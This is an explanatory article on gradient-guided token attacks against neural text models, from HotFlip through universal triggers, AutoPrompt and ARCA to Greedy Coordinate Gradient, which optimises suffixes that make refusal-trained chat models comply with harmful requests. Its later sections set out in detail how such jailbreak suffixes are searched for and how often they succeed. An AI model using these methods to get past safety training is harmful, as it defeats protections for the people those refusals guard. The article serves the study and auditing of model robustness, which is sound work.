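# HotFlip and the gradient-guided token attacks that followed it

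## How HotFlip uses a gradient to choose a token swap

HotFlip finds small changes to a text that cause a neural network to misclassify it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues posted the short paper *HotFlip* in December 2017 and presented it at the July 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The method attacks text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as sports news or business news. An attacker runs one forward and one backward pass through the network to estimate how much each possible single-character replacement would damage the prediction. Other researchers later used the same estimate in attacks on large language models. The best known of these is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (2023), which targets models trained to refuse harmful requests.

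### Adversarial examples in images and in text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) add in their survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, that a good one should also escape human notice. HotFlip requires white-box access, which means the attacker has the model's parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

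HotFlip uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from a chosen target. Here the target is the correct label, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The gradient has one entry for every number in the input, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose a little. An attacker uses these entries to change the input while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas training computes gradients with respect to the parameters and adjusts those.

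An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss, and the picture will look the same. Text can't be changed this way because it is made of discrete tokens, the characters, words or pieces of words that a model reads. The model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the entry for the token present is 1 and the rest are 0. With a three-token vocabulary, moving (1, 0, 0) along the gradient might give (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which doesn't represent any token. Ebrahimi (2018) notes in a doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, that a gradient step from a valid text almost surely lands on an invalid one.

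Moving one layer into the network does not help. There the model multiplies the one-hot vector by a table to look up the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token internally. Embeddings are made of ordinary decimals, but only one embedding per token in the vocabulary is valid. The usual measures of a "small" change to an image also do not carry over to text. Wang and colleagues note that two single-word edits count as equally small, even if one substitutes a synonym and the other reverses the meaning.

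### The swap estimate

Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the one-hot vectors and described the swap itself as a vector. To replace token a with token b at position i, subtract 1 from the entry for a and add 1 to the entry for b. Call this change v. It is a large step, but it always leads from one valid text to another. For a loss J and an input x, the first-order approximation from calculus is

J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v

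where ∇J(x) is the gradient. Since v is zero everywhere except for one −1 and one +1, the product on the right shrinks to two terms:

swap estimate = gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

Here gᵢ(b) is the gradient entry for token b at position i. One backward pass computes this entry for every token at every position, including tokens that are not in the text. The attacker can estimate the effect of any swap with one subtraction, without running the model on the altered text. By the chain rule, this estimate equals the dot product of the embedding difference (b's embedding minus a's) with the gradient at that position's embedding. The estimate is large when a swap moves the embedding far in a direction that raises the loss.

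A toy case shows both how the estimate works and how it fails. Take an alphabet of three letters, a, b and c, and the two-letter text "ab". Write the one-hot vector at the first position as (p₁, p₂, p₃) and at the second as (q₁, q₂, q₃), and suppose the loss is

J = 0.2p₁ + 0.5p₂ − 0.1p₃ + 0.9q₁ − 0.4q₁² + 0.4q₂ + 0.6q₃

For "ab", p₁ and q₂ are 1 and the rest are 0, so the loss is 0.6. The gradient is (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) at the first position and (0.9, 0.4, 0.6) at the second. Four swaps are possible.

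| Swap | New text | Swap estimate | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a to b, first position | bb | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | +0.3 |
| a to c, first position | cb | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 | −0.3 |
| b to a, second position | aa | 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 | +0.1 |
| b to c, second position | ac | 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 | +0.2 |

The estimate ranks "aa" first, but computing the exact loss by running the model on all four texts shows that "bb" gives the highest loss and "aa" the third highest. The estimate is wrong because the squared term makes the loss rise steeply near q₁ = 0 and almost level off by q₁ = 1, while the gradient gives only the slope at q₁ = 0. The table also shows why the subtraction matters. The entry for c at the second position (0.6) is larger than the entry for b at the first (0.5), but the swap to c gains less because the letter it replaces was already contributing more to the loss.

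Real networks are also nonlinear, so the gradient only approximates how much a swap will raise the loss. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, a follow-up on translation, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) made the character flip with the highest estimated rise in loss in every word of German test sentences, then compared the estimates with the true rises. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical order. The estimate can therefore separate promising swaps from poor ones, but its top-ranked swap may not be the best. For this reason, several later attacks use the estimate only to shortlist tokens, then compute the actual loss for each one.

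### Insertions, deletions and searching for several changes

Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a flip at one position followed by a flip at every later position in the word, and add up the estimates. They treat a deletion the same way, with the characters shifting left. The raw scores of these multi-flip edits are not comparable with that of a single flip, so they divide each score by √(2N), where N is the number of flips.

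One edit is often not enough to change the label. The estimate is reliable only near the text at which the attacker computed the gradient, so each further edit needs a new gradient. A greedy attacker makes the edit with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Beam search reduces the risk of a bad early choice by keeping the b highest-scoring altered texts at each step and extending all of them. It stops after r edits or when the classifier errs. The original version scores a sequence of edits by summing their estimates, each computed from the text just before that edit.

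HotFlip's beam search takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes, where b is the beam width and r is the number of edits. Measuring the true loss of every candidate would take on the order of brL|V| forward passes, because the attacker would have to try each of |V| characters at each of L positions, for every text in the beam, at every step. With a beam of 10, five edits, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 passes of each kind, while measuring every candidate needs about 700,000 forward passes.

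Ebrahimi's dissertation compares HotFlip's gradient search with a search that uses true losses. On short news sentences, averaging 44 characters, the true-loss search fooled the classifier with a single edit 59% of the time. The gradient search did so 34% of the time, even with a beam twice as wide. Both searches eventually succeeded on every sentence, but the gradient search needed about one more edit on average and ran roughly 90 times faster. *White-to-Black*, a 2019 paper that trains a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices, points out that HotFlip carries nothing over from one text to the next and has to run the whole search again each time.

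### Results on news classification

The main experiments used AG's News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier processed text character by character. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker change up to 10% of an article's characters, using beam search with a beam size of 10. They ruled out any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, since turning one real word into another is more likely to alter the meaning. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's prediction for an article about Soweto from "world" at 57% confidence to "science and technology" at 95%.

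Beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles even when success required a wrong answer with 0.9 confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of the chosen edits were flips. The dissertation also reports controls on a very similar set-up. Random edits succeeded 2.7% of the time at the 0.5 threshold, and a beam search guided by random numbers instead of gradients succeeded only 6.2% of the time. So the search procedure contributes little without the information from the gradient.

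Crowd workers labeled 600 articles, half of them altered, to test whether the changes also misled people. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the attacked ones. Choosing among four topics is a lenient test of whether meaning survived, and the typos were visible. Still, these limitations can't easily explain why accuracy fell by less than two points for people while the classifier failed almost completely.

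The edits transferred poorly, meaning they were much less effective against a network they were not made for. When Ebrahimi passed successful flips to a second character-level classifier with a different design, its error rate rose from 9.07% to 12.20%. The same number of random flips raised it to 9.63%.

### Training against the attack

HotFlip takes little compute, so it can generate attacks during training to teach the classifier to withstand them, a defence called adversarial training. This lowered the attack success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error rate on clean text from 8.27% to 7.65%.

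A 69% success rate is still very high, and Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the remaining error as beyond an acceptable level. They attribute it to a mismatch between the attackers used in training and testing. To save time, the training attacker computed one gradient and applied all its top-ranked flips at once. The test attacker used beam search, recomputing the gradient as it went, and was strictly stronger. Researchers had already seen the same problem with images, where the strongest attacks are too slow to use in training and break models trained against weaker ones.

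The paper compares this defence with an older one by Takeru Miyato and colleagues, who add noise directly to embeddings during training. The noise can follow the gradient as freely as it would in an image, because the result doesn't have to match a real token, but it therefore never produces text that an attacker could type. Adapted to characters, this method lowered the attack's success rate only to 87.43%, compared with 95.63% after training on random character changes. The test somewhat favours HotFlip training, because the attack used for scoring belongs to the same family as the one used for training. The HotFlip-trained model also made slightly fewer errors than the noise-trained one on clean text, where it has no such advantage (7.65% against 8.03%).

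### Why swapping whole words was harder

The same derivation works for a classifier that reads words instead of characters. The one-hot vectors have an entry for each word, and the formula stays the same. However, a word swap can change what the text means. Readers still understand a misspelt "mood", but if the attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer, so the swap doesn't count as a successful attack.

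To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted a word swap in film reviews only under strict conditions. The embeddings of the two words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction), and the words had to be the same part of speech. The rules also excluded very common function words and inflections of the same word. Under these conditions, they found 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one hostile review, replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the classifier's label. But they concede that such cases are too rare to pose much of a threat. The requirement to preserve meaning explains this rarity at least as much as any robustness in the classifier, and an attacker with no original meaning to preserve would not face that requirement.

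### Gradient-guided attacks before HotFlip

Before HotFlip, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used gradients to choose replacement words in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Because only finitely many embeddings are valid, they computed the direction in which a word's embedding should move, then chose the dictionary word whose embedding, minus the original's, best matched the signs of that direction. By changing about 9 words in reviews averaging 71, they fooled their classifier on every review it had been trained on. Like HotFlip's swap estimate, their method used a difference of embeddings and a gradient, but it kept only the signs, so it couldn't predict how much a swap would change the loss. It also didn't rank positions, and because it didn't constrain meaning, it produced sentences such as one beginning "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

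Attacks on malware detectors come closer to the formula. These detectors represent a program as a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program has some feature. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) repeatedly switched on whichever absent feature had the largest derivative for the "harmless" output. They used the same kind of first-order reasoning for a simpler edit. Turning a 0 into a 1 removes nothing, so there is no second term to subtract. They avoided switching features off because doing so might break the program. *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, from December 2017, the same month as HotFlip, describes an attack that both removes and adds features. The attack disables one feature in one round and enables another in the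 next, recomputing the derivatives in between, so it chooses the removal and the addition separately.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, took gradients with respect to one-hot characters, as HotFlip does. They used them to locate the phrases that mattered most to a classifier, then altered those phrases with inserted facts, deletions or common misspellings. The January 2019 version of their paper lists the gradient entries for both the outgoing and the incoming letters when "film" becomes "flim", which is enough to compute the swap estimate. But they took the typo from a list of known misspellings and used the gradient to confirm that it moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Ebrahimi and colleagues combined the removal and the addition into one score and ranked all swaps at all positions by it.

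### From wrong labels to chosen words

The translation follow-up kept HotFlip's gradient-based estimate but changed the loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked systems that translate French, German and Czech into English character by character. Their controlled attack raises the loss on a single word of the translation to remove it. To put a chosen word in its place, their targeted attack lowers the loss on that new word. For instance, a few wrong letters in the German word for psychotherapist changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English.

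Gradients helped substantially only when the attack had a specific goal. Random edits were nearly as effective at ruining a translation, and slightly better when swapping neighbouring letters in German. Removing one chosen word from a translation of French text took 1.9 character changes on average with gradients and 7.7 without. Targeted attacks were harder still. Most of the experiments aimed for the model's second most likely word, and aiming for the hundredth most likely cut the success rate by more than a factor of ten. The beam search for these attacks also improved on the original by ranking each candidate by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit, instead of summing estimates alone.

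Adversarial training looked far more successful here than on news articles. It raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 5.36 to 31.94 on attacked French sentences, and lowered it by less than half a point on clean text. But this time the test attack used the same quick, one-gradient method as the training attack, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would fare against a stronger search. The same model scored 7.78 on text with heavy random noise, which it had not seen in training.

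## Universal triggers, AutoPrompt and ARCA

HotFlip edits existing text and has to preserve its meaning, which rules out most word swaps. Three later methods kept HotFlip's gradient-based estimate of a swap's effect but avoided this constraint by choosing new tokens freely. A universal adversarial trigger (2019) is one short sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen prediction on many inputs. AutoPrompt (2020) uses the same kind of search to measure what a model has learned. ARCA (2023) searches for a prompt and an output together, so that developers can find harmful behaviour before they release a model.

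### One trigger for many inputs

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a token sequence that would work in front of any input, whereas a HotFlip attacker must run a new search for each text. Finding such a sequence takes white-box access to the model, but anyone can then use it without that access.

HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label of a single text. The trigger search lowers the average loss on a chosen wrong label ỹ across a dataset:

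minimise over t_adv: E_t [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here f is the model, t_adv is the trigger, t is an input from the dataset and E_t is the average over those inputs. The search starts from a placeholder such as "the the the", puts it in front of a batch of inputs, and averages the gradient over the batch. At each position i in the trigger, it scores every token in the vocabulary by

(e′ − eᵢ) · ḡᵢ

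where e′ is the candidate's embedding, eᵢ is the current token's embedding and ḡᵢ is the averaged gradient. This is HotFlip's swap estimate in its embedding form, averaged over many texts. The best candidates have the most negative scores, since the aim is now to lower the loss.

The search shortlists the k top-ranked tokens, tries each one in the trigger, and runs the model to measure the true loss on the batch. It works through the trigger from left to right, keeps the sequences with the lowest true loss in a beam, and repeats this on new batches.

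### Where the exact check came from

Wallace and colleagues were already checking shortlisted tokens using their true losses a year before AutoPrompt, which often gets the credit for this step. HotFlip had relied on estimates alone, and the translation follow-up by Ebrahimi and colleagues had only partly replaced them with true losses.

Wallace and colleagues point to a similar procedure in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (He and Glass, 2018). He and Glass wanted to know whether chatbots trained on mostly friendly conversations could still produce insults. Their algorithm visits one word position at a time, uses the gradient to pick 100 candidate words, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. They describe 100 words as 1% of the vocabulary, so this takes far less computation than trying every word.

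He and Glass arrived at this method after an easier one failed. They first treated the input as continuous and found embeddings that made the chatbot produce 95% of a list of ordinary replies. The figure fell to 63.4% when they instead optimised one-hot vectors, with a penalty that favoured valid ones, and to zero when they rounded those vectors to real words.

Wallace and colleagues found that for triggers too, exactly checking several candidates per position worked much better on sentiment classification than taking the one with the best estimate. A wider beam added little for classification but helped considerably on question answering.

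### What the triggers did

On film reviews, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words that express sentiment, so it couldn't choose an obvious trigger such as an insult. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", and putting those three words in front of positive reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers were stronger, with one word cutting accuracy to 46% and ten words cutting it to 13%.

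In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the single word "nobody" to the front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. The trigger was optimised on that model and one other, but it also cut a third model's accuracy on entailment examples from 90.88% to 0.50%.

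For question answering, the triggers were text inserted into a passage to make the model pick out an answer of the attacker's choosing. They succeeded on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Inserting the false answer without the optimised words around it succeeded on only 14% to 29%, so those words accounted for much of the effect.

The biggest departure from HotFlip was an attack on GPT-2, a language model that continues a text instead of labelling it. A fluent model won't write the same sentence after every input, so the researchers aimed for a type of content. They wrote thirty racist statements and optimised a six-token trigger to make such statements more likely. The resulting trigger was nonsensical and ended with the name of a racial group. Given only this trigger, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, which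 the researchers labelled by hand, compared with 2 of 100 when given only the name of the group.

The same trigger produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from the 345-million-parameter version, although the search had never used that model. This is an easy test of transfer because the two models belong to the same family. The samples also had no user text after the trigger, so the percentages don't measure how well it works across inputs. "Universal" in this work means that a trigger works across inputs, not across models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that transfer among 13 open models was inconsistent. The trigger also had no safeguard to overcome, because GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

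### Why a single word could work

A trigger that works on almost every input must exploit something general about the model. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues traced it to the training data. They measured how strongly each word goes with each label using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) p(label) ) ]

A high value means that the word and the label occur together more often than expected by chance. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction. People who wrote contradicting sentences for the dataset had evidently used it often, and the models had learned to use it as a shortcut for predicting that label.

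The researchers then tested this explanation without gradients by putting words with the highest PMI for contradiction in front of entailment examples. Ordinary words such as "no" and "tv" cut one model's accuracy to between 1% and 4%. A shared shortcut is also a plausible reason why these triggers transferred so well, since all the models had learned from the same data.

This account has limits. Triggers mostly failed to turn other labels into entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associate entailment with words that the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair. In question answering, triggers built from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the false answer alone. The models' weakness in that task lay more in how they matched answers to question types. When the researchers cut each question down to its first word, such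 as "who?", the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

### AutoPrompt: the same search without an attack

If a few tokens can bring out a model's biases, they may also bring out its knowledge. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same trigger search but replaced the attacker's target with the correct answer. The researchers studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words. To test for sentiment, they gave the model a film review, then the trigger tokens, then a blank, and used the model's probabilities for words in the blank to classify the review. Since the model's parameters stay fixed, the researchers treat success as evidence of what it had already learned.

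Several words can stand for the same label y, so the method adds up their probabilities:

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(blank = w | prompt), summed over the words w that stand for y

For each trigger position, it then shortlists the tokens that the gradient predicts will raise this probability the most:

V_cand = top-k over w in V of [ w_in · ∇ log p(y | prompt) ]

V is the vocabulary, w_in is the embedding of candidate w, and the gradient is taken at the current trigger token's embedding. The formula omits HotFlip's subtraction of the current token's term because the search handles one position at a time. That term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so omitting it does not change the ranking.

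The method then checks the k candidates exactly by running the model once for each, and keeps the token that gives the correct labels the highest probability. This check uses a different batch of examples from the one that supplied the gradient, which makes the method less likely to pick a token that suits only a few inputs. It also measures each prompt on held-out data during the search and returns the best one.

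On the film-review dataset SST-2, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt's trigger, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. The gap was wider for BERT, at 82.3% compared with 63.2%. But the search for trigger tokens may not explain all of the improvement. The handwritten prompt used one word for each label ("terrible" and "fantastic"), while AutoPrompt could use several. In a separate test, going from one label word to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about ten points, and changing the number of trigger tokens made little difference.

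The second main test was fact retrieval, in which the model completes statements about facts such as a person's birthplace. AutoPrompt found one trigger for each of 41 relations. With these triggers, BERT's top prediction was correct for 43.3% of facts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt per relation and 31.1% for handwritten prompts. To keep answers out of the triggers, Shin and colleagues excluded proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data.

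The AutoPrompt paper describes prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a poor result may only mean that the prompt was bad. A good result doesn't quite prove knowledge either, because the search learns from labelled examples. The paper acknowledges that when one answer dominates those examples, the prompt often just makes that answer more likely, so it can score well without retrieving individual facts.

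Another experiment gives better evidence that BERT was recalling facts. When the researchers supplied a sentence stating each fact, BERT gave the right answer 90.73% of the time. When they made the sentences false, BERT gave the answer stated in the text only 56.43% of the time. An older model built to extract facts from text scored about 58% in both cases. BERT's lead therefore came largely from facts it had learned in training.

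### ARCA: searching for the prompt and the output together

The earlier searches need a target label, an answer or a set of example outputs. An auditor checking a model before release may know only what kind of behaviour to look for, such as an abusive reply to an innocuous prompt. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats both the prompt x and the output o as unknown. The auditor writes a function φ(x, o) that scores the behaviour, and the method searches for a high-scoring pair in which o is the text the model produces from x by choosing the most likely token at each step.

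That last condition is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient. Jones and colleagues replace it with the log-probability of the output:

maximise over x and o: φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The weight λ controls how much the probability counts. The algorithm, Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), updates one token of the prompt or output at a time. It uses an estimate to shortlist replacements, then runs the exact check on the shortlist. It also changes the estimate in two ways.

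The first change deals with output tokens. For a three-token output, the log-probability is

log p(o | x) = log p(o₁ | x) + log p(o₂ | x, o₁) + log p(o₃ | x, o₁, o₂)

Suppose the search is replacing o₂. The ordinary estimate uses the gradient at o₂'s embedding, but the model uses that embedding only in the third term, when it predicts o₃. In the second term, o₂ is the token being predicted, so it only determines which probability to look up. The gradient therefore reflects how well o₂ leads to o₃, but not how likely o₂ is after the earlier text. Because o₃ is the last token, the gradient of the log-probability at its embedding is zero.

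ARCA computes the missing term exactly, using one forward pass on the prompt and the earlier output tokens. That pass gives the term for every candidate at once, because a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. ARCA then adds the term to a gradient estimate of the rest of the objective.

ARCA's second change is where it computes the gradient. HotFlip and its successors compute it at the current token, but a candidate's embedding may be far away, where the slope is different. ARCA tries randomly chosen tokens in that position, 32 in the experiments, computes the gradient at each, and averages them. In the earlier example with a three-letter alphabet, averaging the gradients at "aa", "ab" and "ac" lowers the estimate for changing "ab" to "aa" from 0.5 to about 0.23, much closer to the true rise of 0.1.

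### How much the changes helped

Jones and colleagues first compared how well ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA could find a prompt that would produce a fixed output. GBDA optimises a probability distribution over tokens instead of making swaps. The target outputs were short toxic comments posted under online articles, including 592 that were three tokens long. No prompt could share tokens with its target, which ruled out copying.

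Some comments may have no prompt that works, so the researchers also report a normalised success rate, which counts only the targets that at least one run of any of the three methods reached. This raises every method's score without changing their order. The normalised rate also depends on which methods are compared, because a target drops out if all three miss it, even if a suitable prompt exists. The table gives results for a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters, averaged over prompt lengths. The senator tests use the ordinary success rate.

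| Target output | ARCA | AutoPrompt | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token toxic comments (normalised) | 58% | 29% | 4% |
| Names of US senators, any prompt | 72% | 58% | 5% or less |
| Names of US senators, lowercase prompts only | 55% | 30% | 5% or less |

ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt here comes entirely from averaging gradients, because the exact term does not help rank candidate tokens when the output is fixed. Without normalisation, every method succeeded less than half the time on three-token comments.

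The exact term mattered when the researchers did not fix the output in advance. They searched for non-toxic prompts with toxic continuations, and ARCA found them reliably on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, while AutoPrompt never found one. AutoPrompt also never found a French or German prompt that GPT-2 continues in English. ARCA did, though it failed more often than on the toxicity task.

These results depend on how the auditor defines the behaviour. Jones and colleagues scored toxicity one word at a time rather than with a neural classifier, because the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. A prompt therefore counts as non-toxic if no single word looks offensive, even when the words are suggestive together. Similarly, many of the "French" prompts are strings of French-looking fragments that no French speaker would write.

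To test transfer, the researchers took 100 of the prompts that had made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments and ran them on GPT-3. GPT-3's output began with the same token as GPT-2's for half of the prompts, but it was toxic for only about 20% and matched the whole comment for 4%. The 20% is hard to interpret without the toxicity rate for unoptimised prompts, since many of the prompts from this experiment contained insults themselves.

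### Token search as an auditing tool

Jones and colleagues considered the simpler option of using the scoring function to block a deployed model's high-scoring outputs, but they prefer to audit the model before deployment. A filter slows down every reply and also blocks harmless text that happens to score highly. An audit can tolerate such false alarms, and it can reveal a whole class of failures even if the function recognises only some of them. However, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is safe, and the researchers say that certifying the absence of a failure is an unsolved problem.

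Researchers have since used token search for related tasks. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose toolkit *TROPT* brings these methods together, list testing what models have memorised, studying how they work internally, and recovering the prompt behind a generated image. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) adapts the ARCA formulation to reconstruct the prompt behind a given output. Several different prompts can make the same output likely, so finding one of them does not establish which one the user typed.

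Auditors now have an alternative that produces more natural test cases, in which one language model writes test inputs for another and a classifier scores the resulting conversations. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes and builds on this approach. Jones and colleagues had compared ARCA with an early version of it. They granted that the early version gave more natural prompts, but argued that ARCA needed far less computation and was better at finding rare, specific behaviours.

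For an auditor who wants an explanation, a prompt's readability can matter more than its score. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it generate only number sequences. They then searched for the instruction that best accounted for those numbers. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known successor to the methods above, found prompts that fitted the data better than no prompt (a loss of 0.470 against 0.523), but they were gibberish, and none of its 20 runs named the animal. Their own method, SALVE, first optimises embeddings that need not match any real tokens, then has the model put them into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. It named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

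## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and the attack on aligned models

The searches that made GPT-2 produce toxic text had no refusals to overcome. By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers called the resulting models "aligned", meaning only that they had this training. In June 2023, existing token searches mostly failed against such a model. A month later, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) succeeded with a search that differs only slightly from AutoPrompt's.

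### Why the early failures were not evidence of robustness

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested ARCA and GBDA against three models. GPT-2 had no chat training. LLaMA, as the paper describes it, had learned to chat but not to refuse. Vicuna was LLaMA trained further to prevent toxic output. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to a conversation and had to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

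ARCA was built for a task in which the attacker controls the text right up to the output. Attacking a chat model is harder because the chat program inserts a fixed marker after the user's message to start the model's turn, so the attacker doesn't control the text immediately before the reply. With the added tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA's success rates were 16%, 10% and 1%.

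The drop from 61% to 8% may reflect alignment training, but a low success rate can also mean that the search was weak. When the added tokens came before the question, ARCA's success on LLaMA fell to 2%, although LLaMA had not learned to refuse anything.

To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to build test problems with known solutions. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia and recorded how GPT-2 continued each one after a huge number of preceding sequences. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but a preceding open bracket can make it a closing bracket instead. They chose continuations that occurred about once in a million tries, then tested whether each attack could find any preceding tokens that would produce them.

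ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Because both attacks missed most of the known solutions on GPT-2, their failure to find any on Vicuna wouldn't show that none exist.

These tests used harmless strings and an unaligned model, so they measured the strength of the search but did not show whether text attacks on aligned models existed. Carlini and colleagues found a hint that such attacks existed when they attacked models that also accept images. These models convert an image into embeddings, which are fed to a language model. Because pixels can change by tiny amounts, ordinary gradient methods work, and the optimised images produced the chosen toxic output in every case. Some embeddings could evidently defeat the alignment training, although they might not correspond to any text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured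 that a better search over text might also defeat it.

### A loss on the first words of the reply

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG the following month. They leave the user's harmful request intact and add a suffix of 20 tokens, which the search then changes to minimise

L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σ log p(t_h | x, t₁ … t_{h−1}), summed over h = 1 to H

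Here x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and t₁ … t_H are the tokens of a target opening for the reply. The target is an acceptance that restates the request, starting with words such as "Sure, here is". The loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with the target.

Zou and colleagues target only the start of a compliant answer because a model that has begun to comply usually carries on, a pattern already known from handwritten attacks. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because it would favour one wording when many would do, and it would fit only one request. They also found that the target needs to restate the request. If it were only "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

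Producing the target opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because a model can begin with those words and then refuse. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests to Meta's aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat. The output matched the target exactly for 54% of the requests, but an automated judge counted only 38% of the attacks as successful.

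### How GCG searches

Each step of the search has four parts:

1. One backward pass gives the gradient entry for every token in the vocabulary at all 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. It draws 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists.
4. It runs the model on all 512 altered prompts and makes the swap with the lowest true loss.

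With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 640,000 single swaps are possible at each step. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and GCG checks 512 of them. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps per attack, for a total of 256,000 exact checks.

Unlike HotFlip, GCG doesn't need to subtract the current token's gradient entry, because it shortlists tokens separately for each position and compares substitutions at different positions only by their true losses.

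At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests all of that step's candidate replacements there, so the step achieves little if that position has no good replacement. GCG tests the same number of candidates across the whole suffix, about 26 per position on average, and makes the best swap it finds.

To find one suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses:

minimise over the suffix s: Σ_j L_j(request j followed by s)

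To find one suffix that works on several requests, Greedy Coordinate Gradient sums the gradients across requests to shortlist replacement tokens, then sums the true losses to choose the swap. It limits the length of each gradient before summing so that no single request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than optimising for every request from the start.

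The sum can also run over several models. If they share a vocabulary, their gradients have matching entries and add up directly. Suffixes optimised on several open models also worked on some commercial ones, though their success varied widely.

### Results with white-box access

Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, with two kinds of test. In the first, the attacker must make the model output an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average, and may use the whole user message. In the second, the attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request and succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. AutoPrompt used the same loss, suffix length and number of checks as GCG, so the comparison isolates the effect of how each method chooses positions.

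| Test | Vicuna-7B: GCG | Vicuna-7B: AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat: GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat: AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful strings | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Requests, one suffix for each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| 25 requests, one shared suffix | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| The same suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

GBDA and PEZ, another method that works through embeddings, never produced an exact string and succeeded on at most 11% of requests.

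GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt depended on the difficulty of the task. For requests to Vicuna, AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, did almost as well once it had the right loss. Checking all token positions, as GCG does, mattered for eliciting exact strings and for attacking Llama-2.

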